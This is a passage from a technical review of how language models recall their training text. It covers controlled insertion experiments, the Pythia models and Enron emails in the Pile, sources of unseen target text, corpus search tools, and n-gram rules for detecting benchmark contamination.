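Counting exact copies can also miss some of the exposure. One of the inserted tests, ELLie, asks about sentences with words left out, and many of its items share a first sentence. The standard models scored almost zero on it, but the models with insertions scored over 50% even on items that were never inserted, because they had trained on other items with the same first sentence. Emails in a thread also often quote each other, so an Enron email that was not in the training data may still contain text that the model trained on several times.

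### The amount of other training text

More training on other text weakens recall. Bordt and colleagues spread 12 copies of each item evenly through the training of a 124-million-parameter model. With twice the compute-optimal amount of training data, the model scored 18 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 15 times the compute-optimal amount, the difference was too small to detect. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger Hubble models. They inserted the same text into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and on nearly all tests, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies in the longer run.

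Both experiments kept the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew. A real web corpus also gains copies of popular texts as it grows, so a larger corpus dilutes a private email more than it dilutes a famous speech or a widely shared test question. Dilution can't explain why OPT recalled so little of the Pile, since Wei and colleagues list the OPT models they compared as trained on only 180 billion tokens, fewer than Pythia.

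To see how recall fades, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies between one and two times the compute-optimal amount of training, then continued on ordinary text. After one compute-optimal amount of ordinary text, even items with 4 copies still had a measurable advantage over held-out items. After five, accuracy was no higher on items with 144 copies than on held-out items. They call this complete forgetting, but they define it by accuracy, and a small difference in loss could remain without changing the model's answers.

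*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later reported a less reassuring result for heavy repetition. In a similar test on another model, the advantage from 144 copies was still statistically significant after further training equal to five times the compute-optimal amount. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training on more fresh text reduces the effect in their mathematics experiments.

Recall also fades in larger models, but they need to train on more new text before it does. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly trained OLMo-7B on four copies of each item from four tests, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After they resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining schedule, 87% of the gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the other two tests no longer showed a significant gain. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, with about a sixth of the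 parameters, followed almost the same curve with about a sixth of the tokens. This suggests that fresh tokens per parameter predict forgetting better than the number of tokens alone, although two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

The text also has to be new. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, the advantage in loss levelled off above zero. Fine-tuning in a transfer experiment is more like this case than like further pretraining. A set of 1,100 tokens contains almost no fresh text, so the experimenter shouldn't expect fine-tuning to remove what the model recalls.

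### When the copies come in training

A model has more time to forget text it sees early in training. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted extra text only during particular parts of the run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the final model showed no sign of memorising them. When they came only in the last quarter, it recalled more than a model that saw the same insertions spread through the whole run.

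Bordt and colleagues found a slightly different pattern when they spread the copies at random and compared items whose copies happened to fall mostly early, mostly late or evenly. Items with mostly early copies gained least, as expected, but items with evenly spaced copies gained more than those with mostly late ones. The results don't really conflict, because random placement rarely puts every copy at the end, whereas Wei and colleagues packed up to 256 copies into the final quarter. Spreading copies across training and having a recent copy both seem to help recall.

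Biderman and colleagues earlier found that position in the training order had no effect on memorisation in the original Pythia study. If position makes no difference, the number of memorised passages per batch should follow a Poisson distribution with a constant mean, and they found an extremely good fit. Lesci and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for recent batches in the same family of models, suggest that the different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues measured exact reproduction, which mostly picks out text with many copies, and when those copies are spread throughout the training data, the position of any one copy hardly matters. Lesci and colleagues measured changes in likelihood on ordinary text, which is closer to what a transfer experiment measures.

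It is possible to get a rough idea of forgetting from a developer's training settings. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. Bordt and colleagues therefore calculated how much of an update made at step $t_1$ is left at step $t_2$:

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1-\gamma_i \lambda)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step *i* and λ is the strength of weight decay. In all four settings tested, recall faded faster than *w*, so the model has probably forgotten the text when *w* is close to zero. By this measure, OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

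The formula can support a claim that early text is harmless, but not that late text is a problem, because a high *w* doesn't show that the model has memorised the text. With the settings published for the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, an update from the end of the first quarter of training still has a little over half of its weight at the end, yet text inserted only in that quarter left no measurable trace.

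### Reworded and reformatted items

Recall in the Hubble models often depended on the exact wording and format of the inserted text. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to, into the training data, some as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. Neither format improved accuracy when the test used the other. Accuracy even fell as the number of copies rose for items inserted as multiple-choice questions but tested as completed sentences. The models also did worse on sentences nearly identical to the inserted ones but with the opposite answer than on sentences they had never seen, presumably because they repeated the memorised answer.

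The team also trained models on rephrased questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, and tested them on the originals. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. This is weak evidence that rewording is harmless, because standard models with the same amount of training scored only 25% to 28% on these four-choice questions. Models this weak may be unable to benefit from paraphrases that would help a stronger model. Bordt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from training on rephrased test questions.

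Facts survived rewording better. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each invented biography and asked them to pick out a missing detail, such as the person's university. Shown the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, it did better than that model. Varied wording may therefore weaken recall of a text's exact words while strengthening recall of its facts.

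### Where Pythia and the Pile fall

Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 1.25 times the compute-optimal amount for the model with 12 billion parameters, 2.2 times for 6.9 billion, 5.4 times for 2.8 billion, 11 times for 1.4 billion and 15 times for 1 billion. The largest Pythia models are the most likely to recall their training text, and experimenters are also most likely to choose them because they perform better.

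The Pile's deliberate repeats give most Enron emails two copies, which is between the one and four copies tested in the Hubble experiments. If both copies are placed at random in the training run, about one email in five has a copy in the last tenth of the run. A reasonable guess for the two largest models is a gain of a few points on a multiple-choice test. Effective data is much more sensitive than a multiple-choice score. In the worked example above, a 0.01 drop in loss increased effective data by 13%, and no controlled experiment has yet ruled out an effect of that size from two copies.

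| Situation | Likely effect of overlap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more copies, near compute-optimal training, at least 350 million parameters | Harmful | Gains of 11 points or more on affected items |
| Many copies late in training | Harmful | Little time to forget |
| Up to 12 copies spread through 15 times compute-optimal training | Negligible for accuracy | No detectable gain, though only in a 124-million-parameter model |
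| A few copies early, then at least 5 times compute-optimal training on fresh text | Negligible for accuracy | The gain disappeared; with 144 copies, results differ |
| 1 or 2 copies, near compute-optimal training | Uncertain | Small gains on some tests, none detectable on others |
| Reworded or reformatted test items | Uncertain | No gain in weak models, large gains in one stronger model |
| Few copies, with transfer measured as effective data | Uncertain | A very small drop in loss can matter |
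| Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Pile text with many copies | Harmful | 1.25 to 2.2 times compute-optimal training |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Enron emails | Uncertain | Probably a small effect on accuracy, possibly a large one on effective data |
| Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, Enron emails | Uncertain | More dilution, but no direct test at this size and number of copies |
| Pythia 1B and smaller, Enron emails | Probably negligible for accuracy, uncertain for effective data | At least 15 times compute-optimal training |

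## Choosing target text the model has not seen

The easiest protection against recall is to use target text the model never trained on. Experimenters have four main options, in rough order from weakest to strongest: text newer than the pretraining corpus, private text, generated text about an invented world, or a model trained only on text from before a known date. Combining options gives more protection. For a model trained on the Pile, for example, private emails from 2024 are a safer target than private emails from 2010.

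### Text newer than the corpus

Text written after the corpus builders stopped collecting is new to the model, even if it was written years before the model's release. EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023, but a news article from 2021 is new to them because the Pile was complete by the end of 2020. Sources within a corpus can have different end dates. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues took Wikipedia as of 1 March 2020, Hacker News discussions up to 20 September 2020, and European Parliament proceedings only up to 2012. It is safest to count from the latest end date, which for the Pile means using text from 2021 onwards.

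A developer's stated cutoff may not hold for every subject. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for statements and minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates. They found none dated after 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. This kind of error harms a comparison that treats everything before the cutoff as seen, but someone who only wants new text would just reject some usable documents.

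A document published after a corpus was completed cannot be in that corpus, but it can contain older passages that are. Barnett's mathematics dataset consists of recent papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the printed sample comes from *Maurer-Cartan methods in deformation theory* (2022), a monograph that appeared two years after the Pile was complete. The sampled passage belongs to a new chapter, but the introduction reuses sentences from a paper its authors posted in 2018, when the Pile's arXiv collection was still growing. A date check would pass both parts of the book. New contracts, software licences and textbook definitions also reuse old wording, so even recent text needs to be checked against the corpus.

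Comparing scores on old and new text is harder than choosing a new target, because the texts differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in the model's exposure to them. Earlier work cited by Arunkumar and colleagues found that models predict text less well the further it lies beyond their training period, so a higher loss on newer text may have nothing to do with recall. Evidence from programming tests is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* describes two studies. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to benefit from problems that were on GitHub before their cutoff. In the other, performance did not always fall on problems from after the cutoff.

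### Private text

Web crawlers cannot reach internal emails, unpublished reports and similar documents, whatever their date, as long as they stay private. The Enron emails were ordinary office messages in 2001, but they became public, and researchers were publishing work on them by 2004.

Private documents also contain public text, because people forward news articles, paste in code and quote contracts. An experimenter should remove such passages or score them separately. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the target for overlap or repeating the experiment. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the experimenter has to send the provider the text to test the model. Unless the provider's terms rule out training on that text, the next model may have seen it.

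### Text about an invented world

One way to get facts that nobody has published is to invent the people and events they describe. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write short premises for 100 invented events and expand each one into a list of people, places and other details. GPT-4o then used each list to write documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and wrote questions about each document.

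As one check, the team had GPT-4o answer every question without the document, and used only the questions it couldn't answer in their multiple-choice tests. As another, they gave Llama and Gemma models the start of each document and asked for the last 50 tokens. Before training on the documents, the models reproduced almost none of these endings exactly. After training on all but the held-out documents, they still reproduced almost none of the held-out endings.

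Even so, the invented events were not fully separate. GPT-4o wrote many duplicate questions, and the documents may overlap more than intended. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the documents for two thirds of the events, it improved almost as much on questions about the other third. Training on ordinary web text alone did not produce this improvement. The model must have learned something that the generated documents share, perhaps their style, and the team couldn't separate this from learning the facts. In a transfer experiment, part of the gain from fine-tuning on generated text may come from learning patterns common to the generator's output.

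Fill-in-the-blank templates make this worse, and several earlier sets of invented biographies used them. If nine tenths of the words in each biography come from the template, the average loss after fine-tuning mostly reflects how well the model predicts the template's words.

Language models that generate target text were also trained on the web, and they repeat its stock phrases. The sample biography in Barnett's paper, written by GPT-3.5, includes "a prominent figure" and "From an early age". The wizard and his culture are invented, but these phrases are common in online biographies, and the Pile contains many of those. An invented subject therefore doesn't make every sentence new, though familiarity with such phrases is ordinary knowledge of how biographies read and need not spoil a transfer experiment.

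A published fictional dataset may not stay unseen, because later corpora can include it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released their generation code as well as their data, so an experimenter can generate a new dataset for each study.

### Models trained only on older text

An experimenter can use a model whose training text is too old to contain the target, instead of looking for text that is new to a modern model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, along with models of matching design trained on modern web text.

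One of their tests is close to an ideal transfer experiment. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text and models trained on modern text a few Python programs, then gave each model 100 attempts at each new programming problem. Python did not exist before 1931, so the models trained on the old text had no programs to recall. These models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, but slowly improved with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. One example was a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

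However, the difference between the old and modern models does not measure recall, because the modern models had trained on actual code and the old text was of poorer quality. Levine and colleagues estimate that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions.

Keeping later text out of such a corpus is also difficult. An earlier version of Levine and colleagues' model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although they call these models free of contamination by construction. Some documents have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Modern image-reading models also sometimes insert modern facts when transcribing old text.

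In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that their model, TypewriterLM, had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to volumes of long-running series that the library catalogue had dated by the year each series began.

They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. Under the strict standard, an answer was correct only if it gave the right year and some further information. One version of TypewriterLM passed on 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later events, which is about one event. The low rate on later events is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls so few of the events it probably did train on would also fail to recall most leaked events. The chat version of talkie is a better test because it passed on 34.5% of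 events before its cutoff. It passed on none after its cutoff, or 0.9% under a looser standard.

Filtering by catalogue date alone may not catch any text that is too recent. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and checked 3,978 scans against the Internet Archive's records. The check found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions still in copyright, and 27 user uploads with no statement of rights. The date field had flagged none of these 40. Kocur removed the 13 scans and other suspect documents, but estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus is still post-1918 text from one source, a library of transcribed literature. Even a share this small could contain an experimenter's whole target text, since Enron emails make up only 0.14% of the Pile.

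Ordinary duplicate removal also misses reprints, because two editions of the same Polish novel in different spelling share too few exact word sequences to match. After duplicate removal, Kocur still found that about 6% of the documents sampled for testing were at least half contained in the training text, and moved them out of the test set.

Later training can bring back what the corpus builders removed. Most chat models learn from example conversations, which a modern model usually writes or grades. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore requires both the pretraining text and the example conversations to date from before the cutoff. Luo and colleagues went further by limiting each answer to words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words. An experimenter can avoid the problem by using the base model, which has had none of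 this later training.

Models with recent cutoffs are more practical for most targets, because they know modern English. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024 and DatedGPT has one for every year from 2013 to 2024, though both have under 2 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues used them to test whether other models remember economic history. They gave each model only the date of a quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by the chance that a model ranks a random strong quarter above a random weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. ChronoGPT's 2011 version scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters after its cutoff. It couldn't have remembered those quarters, so it must have learned some association between dates and growth. On a similar question about interest rates, date-limited versions of DatedGPT reached 0.79,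 though on only 31 items. Transfer experiments should therefore measure how well a clean model does on the same items, because assuming it would score at chance can make educated guesses look like recall.

### The five datasets in Barnett's experiment

Barnett's experiment used several of these protections. Barnett fine-tuned each of 15 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model separately on ten amounts of target text, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, and recorded the lowest loss on evaluation text in each run. There were 150 runs for each of five datasets, or 750 in all.

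The fictional encyclopedia was included to show transfer without any memorised text. To make it, a simulation program generated events and personal traits for the inhabitants of a fantasy world, and GPT-3.5 turned these into biographies. The mathematics papers and a statistics textbook for ecologists supplied natural text newer than the Pile. The Enron emails, the one target known to be in the Pile, represented corporate email. The genome of a house cat tested transfer to data very unlike English.

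The argument that the model has not seen the five datasets relies on their publication dates and on how each was created. Barnett does not report searching the Pile for passages from any of them. The genome's date does not show that it is new to the model, because the assembly is from 2017, before the Pile was compiled. It is probably new anyway, since none of the Pile's 22 sources is a genome database, but this too is inferred from where the data came from.

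The table gives the fitted transfer gap, *G*, and the irreducible loss, *E*. The last column gives the loss calculated from the fitted equation for unlimited pretraining and 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data.

| Target | Transfer gap *G* (95% interval) | Irreducible loss *E* | Loss after unlimited pretraining and 1,100 target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 (2.34 to 3.05) | 0.538 | 1.62 |
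| Statistics textbook | 1.305 (0.95 to 1.98) | 1.367 | 1.91 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 (0.44 to 0.86) | 1.373 | 1.57 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 (0.52 to 0.60) | 2.677 | 2.79 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 (0.00 to 0.17) | 1.758 | 1.87 |

The mathematics papers have the smallest gap, even though they are newer than the Pile. If recall were the main influence on *G*, the Enron emails should have the smallest gap instead. This is weak evidence that recall is harmless, because the Enron gap might have been much larger without recall. The mathematics papers also have an advantage because the model was trained on far more text like them. Papers from arXiv make up about 9% of the Pile, roughly 64 times the share of the Enron emails.

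The genome result is a reason not to read *G* as a simple distance from the Pile. The genome's interval lies inside Enron's, yet DNA is surely further from the Pile than office email is. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure to learn. With a string of random digits, a model only has to learn that the digits are random, and after that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning can help much, so the gap would be small even if nothing useful had transferred.

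The encyclopedia has the opposite problem. Its biographies share cultures, wars and royal families that a model can learn about only through fine-tuning, so a large gap is expected. We can infer little from it about how large the gap would be for real emails that the model hadn't seen. The last column also shows how much the comparison depends on *E*. The encyclopedia has by far the largest gap but the second-lowest predicted loss, because its fitted irreducible loss is so low. That fitted value is uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.81.

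The two versions of the Enron emails also differ in format. Gao and colleagues kept only the body of each email, but the sample that Barnett prints begins with 14 lines of headers, such as message numbers and folder names. If the rest of the dataset looks the same, the model had trained on the messages but not on much of the text around them. A model can learn the headers' fixed pattern from a few examples, which might be why extra fine-tuning data lowers the loss faster for Enron than for the other three English datasets. The published results don't separate headers from messages, so they can't confirm this.

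With subject, format and predictability all changing between datasets, nobody can work out from these five gaps how much recall lowered the Enron figure.

### The missing control

To isolate the effect of recall, an experimenter needs emails that the model has not seen but that otherwise resemble the Enron emails in its training data. The Pile's validation and test splits should each contain about a thousand Enron emails, judging by the sizes that Gao and colleagues report. The training set has no verbatim copies of these emails, but it could contain replies that quote them, so the experimenter would first have to discard any held-out email that shares long passages with the training text.

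These emails can show whether the model recalls individual messages, but not how much it gained from training on other messages by the same staff about the same deals. That requires emails from outside the Pile altogether. A better version of the experiment would strip all headers, keep the same checkpoints and fine-tuning sizes, and fit the equation to three targets:

- **Enron emails from the Pile's training set.** This repeats the original measurement.
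- **Enron emails from the held-out splits.** If their gap is larger, the difference estimates the effect of recalling individual emails.
- **Private emails from other companies.** These should match the Enron emails in period, length and purpose. Any further increase in the gap combines the benefit of knowing Enron with real differences between companies, so several companies would be better than one.

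The only cleaner test is to train the same model again on the Pile without the Enron emails. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 100,000 times the computing in all 750 of Barnett's runs. The three-target version would take less computing than the original experiment, since it needs only 450 runs of the same size.

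## Searching the training corpus for copied text

An experimenter screening the held-out Enron emails for that control has to search the Pile's training set for the wording of each one. The same kind of search can show whether a target is really new and which test questions a model may have trained on. It finds little besides copied wording, so detecting paraphrases and translations requires other methods.

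### The steps of a search

1. Obtain the version of the corpus that the model trained on, including any repeats.
2. Put the corpus and the target into the same form, usually by changing capitals to lower case, removing punctuation and turning every line break or run of spaces into one space.
3. Choose the unit of comparison (words, tokens or characters) and the shortest match that counts.
4. Search the corpus for every run of that length in the target.
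5. Score each item, for example by the share of its tokens that lie inside a match.
6. Set the score above which an item counts as contaminated.
7. Read a sample of the matches in their original documents, including some just above and just below the threshold.

The version searched matters for the Pile, which takes up 825 GiB before its deliberate repeats and 1,254 GiB as distributed, according to *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023). *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports 210.6 million documents in the copy it examined, about two thirds of which had at least one exact duplicate. Searching the distributed copy gives the number of times a passage occurs in one pass over the data, which is the number that matters for recall. This count is too high for the deduplicated Pythia models, but a passage missing from the full Pile is also missing from their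 training data.

Very short matches are mostly coincidences. In a large sample of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. Fifty characters is about eight English words. An "8-gram" in a paper may be eight words or eight tokens, and eight tokens are usually shorter because tokenisers split many words.

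Scoring whole items for copied text suits tests made of separate questions. When an experiment measures loss on running text, it is better to record which tokens lie inside a match. An email may quote one paragraph from the Pile and otherwise be new, and a yes-or-no label for the whole email would not show which part was copied.

### How the search tools work

The simplest tool is a list of hashed n-grams. A hash function turns each run of *n* words or tokens into a number, and identical runs always give the same number. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, hashed every n-gram in two pretraining corpora and 13 tests, then looked for numbers that appeared in both a corpus and a test. Storing only the target's hashes and checking each corpus n-gram against them takes less memory, but every new target needs another pass through the corpus.

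An index takes longer to build but can be reused for any later query. Elazar and colleagues used the search engine Elasticsearch, which stores, for each word, a list of the documents that contain it. Elasticsearch can find documents that contain several strings at once, such as a question and its answer.

A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. All copies of a string are next to each other, so a search for "an" finds *ana* and *anana*. A program finds the first and last copies by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps even for a trillion characters. The number of entries from the first to the last is the number of copies. The original infini-gram search engine works this way, but its index is about six times the size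 of the text.

*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 0.44 times the size of the text with an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. For each entry in the sorted list, the index stores the character just before it in the text. The program then searches backwards. To find "an" in "banana", it takes the entries that start with "n" (*na* and *nana*) and counts how many have an "a" before them. Both do, so "an" occurs twice. A longer string takes one such step for each character. The original text can be rebuilt from the stored characters, so the index needs no separate copy of it. The index also stores only every 32nd position, and the program computes the others when needed.

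The compression makes some tasks slower. Rebuilding a 3,000-character document from the Pile takes 1.8 seconds, whereas the original infini-gram takes milliseconds. Finding documents that contain two separate strings is impractical.

Marone and Van Durme's tool is much smaller because it can only report whether a string is present. It uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a block of text, several hash functions turn the block into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string, it checks the bits at the string's own positions. A stored block always passes. Any other string passes only if stored blocks happen to have set all of its bits. With the best number of hash functions, the space needed for a false-match rate *p* is

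$$\text{bits per block} = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

For *p* = 0.001, this gives 6.91 / 0.48 ≈ 14.4 bits per block. Making the false-match rate ten times lower adds another 4.8 bits, which increases the size of the filter for the Pile from 27 GB to 36 GB.

To save more space, Marone and Van Durme store only blocks of 50 characters laid end to end, instead of every 50-character string in the corpus. A search still tests every 50-character string in the target, but it can miss a short copy, which may not contain a whole block. If a copied passage starts one character after a block begins, its first 49 characters are the rest of that block, and it needs another 50 to include a whole one. A copy must therefore be at least 99 characters long to guarantee a match.

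Whether the search finds a shorter copy depends on where the block boundaries fall. A passage of *L* characters, with *L* between 50 and 99, contains a whole block in *L* − 49 of the 50 possible alignments, which is 22% of them for 60 characters and 52% for 75. Many test questions are this short, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that it wasn't copied. The Pile's deliberate repeats don't improve the chance of a match, because each copy of a document has its block boundaries in the same places.

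False matches are easier to deal with. An email of 1,000 characters contains 951 overlapping strings of 50 characters, so a false-match rate of 0.1% produces about one false match per email. A long copied passage produces a chain of matches exactly 50 characters apart, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Marone and Van Durme tested newspaper articles from August 2023, long after the Pile was complete, and found no chains and a false-match rate of 0.07%.

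| Tool | Approximate size for the Pile | What a search gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed n-gram list | Depends on the target | Matches, after a pass through the whole corpus |
| Elasticsearch | 2.6 TB | Documents, including those that contain several strings |
| Suffix array | 7.8 TB | Counts and documents |
| FM-index | 0.59 TB | Counts and, more slowly, documents |
| Bloom filter | 0.027 TB | Yes or no for each string |

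The sizes for Elasticsearch and the suffix array are estimates from the ratios that Xu and colleagues give for other corpora.

Two of these tools have public versions for the Pile, so an experimenter can use them without a copy of the corpus. Xu and colleagues released a web page and a programming interface for infini-gram mini, with separate indexes of the Pile's training and validation sets. For the Enron control, an experimenter can therefore search for a held-out email in the training set alone. Marone and Van Durme's web page searches their Bloom filter and highlights the longest match. Elazar and colleagues published their code, but building an index with it requires a copy of the Pile. Hosted services can close, as happened with The Eye's copy of the Pile, so experimenters would be wise to save the queries, the counts and the date.

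### Contamination rules from GPT-3 to 2026

OpenAI meant to remove test data from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of it in. The company then searched for what remained, and other developers adopted variations on its method. Singh and colleagues collected many of these variations. The table adds a recent one from *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

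| Model | Shortest match | When a match counts as contamination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 words, depending on the test | Any match |
| PaLM | 8-grams | Over 70% of the item's 8-grams match |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Any of three randomly chosen strings matches |
| Llama 2 | 10 tokens, with up to 4 substitutions | Matches cover 20% or 80% of the item (two levels) |
| PaLM 2 | 15 tokens | Any match |
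| K2-Horizon | 8 tokens | A weighted overlap score of at least 0.85 |

A small change in the matching rule can double the reported rate. Singh and colleagues compared PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, with the pretraining corpus of Meta's Llama 1 models. They found some overlap in 67.9% of the items with 8-token matches, 33.8% with 10-token matches, and no more than 20% with 13-token matches. The rate also depends on the threshold for flagging an item. Llama 2's rule flagged 8% to 11% of HellaSwag and MMLU at the 80% threshold, but 15% to 26% of HellaSwag and MMLU's humanities questions at the 20% threshold.

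For the Pile, different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. Xu and colleagues took every 50-character string that starts at a new word in a question, and called the question "dirty" if the corpus contained at least 80% of these strings. By this rule, 13.2% of a sample of MMLU questions are dirty in the Pile, but no questions from HellaSwag, GSM8K (school mathematics) or two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, are. However, the public database described in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) lists both HumanEval and MBPP as contaminated in the Pile. The database accepts evidence from many methods and counts any contamination rate above zero, so an entry is a reason to check a test but doesn't estimate how much of it leaked.

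Elazar and colleagues searched for 82 test sets in the Pile and three other corpora, counting a test item as present only if all of its input fields appeared in the same document. Most of the test sets appeared in none of the corpora. One that appeared in the Pile was AESLC, a test of writing subject lines for Enron emails.

Developers also use these rules to clean new training data, and they usually report the share of documents affected. The K2 Team used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, to hash the 8-token runs in each test item, look for them in the training data, and extend each match as far as possible. Decon matches questions on 5 tokens by default, but the team raised this to 8. The score gives rare wording more weight, and a document that copies only a question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. The team removed 88,625 documents. The highest rate in any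 dataset was 0.026% of documents, and MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches.

A tiny share of documents can affect a much larger share of a test. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, ran the same tool on about 62 million documents and flagged only 243, or 0.0004%. Those documents contained 322 matches with MMLU items, which is about 2% of MMLU if each match is with a different question. The paper does not report the match length or the threshold, so its rate is not directly comparable with the K2 Team's.

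Rewriting the training data can also lower the reported contamination rate without removing the content. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used language models to rephrase web pages. Their n-gram search found 735 contaminated documents per billion tokens in the rephrased text and 841 in the original. This is weak evidence for their claim that leaked test data doesn't explain their models' better scores, because rephrasing a leaked question breaks up the n-grams that the search looks for.

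### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues compared the rules by checking whether models do better on the items that each rule flags, a method they call Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). They applied it to 13 tests, using four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and the Pythia models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion. For multiple-choice tests, they searched for the question together with its correct answer.

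They scored each item in four ways:

- **Token-match**, from GPT-3, is the share of the item's tokens that lie inside any matching n-gram.
- **N-gram-match**, from PaLM, is the share of the item's n-grams that match.
- **Token-extend**, from Llama 2, extends each match in both directions, allows a set number of substituted tokens, and takes the share of tokens covered.
- **Longest-match**, their own addition, extends matches in the same way but counts only the longest one.

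Suppose an item has 40 tokens and two separate matches, one of 8 tokens and one of 12. Token-match gives 20/40 = 0.50, and so does token-extend if it allows no substitutions. The item contains 33 runs of 8 tokens, and 6 of them match, so n-gram-match gives 0.18. Longest-match gives 12/40 = 0.30. If the two fragments come from unrelated documents, longest-match is less likely to wrongly flag the item as copied.

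Singh and colleagues chose a threshold using the estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the full test minus its score on the items judged clean. Suppose a rule flags 40 of a test's 100 questions, and the model correctly answers 32 of the flagged questions and 30 of the 60 clean ones. It scores 62% on the full test and 50% on the clean part, so the estimated gain is 12 points. This is smaller than the 30-point difference between its scores on flagged and clean questions because only 40% of the test is flagged.

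A high threshold leaves copied items in the clean part, and a low one flags items that the model has never seen. Both usually reduce the estimated gain. Simply choosing the threshold with the largest gain would be risky when few clean items remain, so Singh and colleagues divided the gain by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\text{estimated performance gain}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full test and *N* is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is about 0.485 and *N* is 60, so *z* is 0.12/0.063 ≈ 1.9. This is just below 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. For each model and test, they chose the threshold with the highest *z*. Taking the highest of many values makes chance results look stronger, so a *z* only slightly above the cut-off is weak evidence.

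Longest-match worked best overall, with 8-token matches, no substitutions and no minimum number of copies in the corpus. At least one metric found a significant gain on 10 of the 13 tests. Across those 10 tests and the seven models, longest-match found a gain in 54 of 70 cases, while the other metrics found one in 33 to 37. The other settings mattered to different degrees:

- Requiring more than 8 tokens, or more than one copy, missed items on which models did better.
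- Allowing up to five substitutions hardly changed the order of the items, so it made little difference to the estimated gain.
- The best threshold varied from 0.04 to 0.40, mostly between tests and much less between models on the same test. A single threshold for every test would therefore work badly.

The exceptions were HellaSwag and, to a lesser degree, PIQA, where the metrics that add up all matches showed larger gains than longest-match. On both tests, the model chooses the answer whose wording it assigns the highest probability, so a common phrase in the correct answer can help even if the phrase comes from an unrelated document. Singh and colleagues doubt that this should count as contamination.

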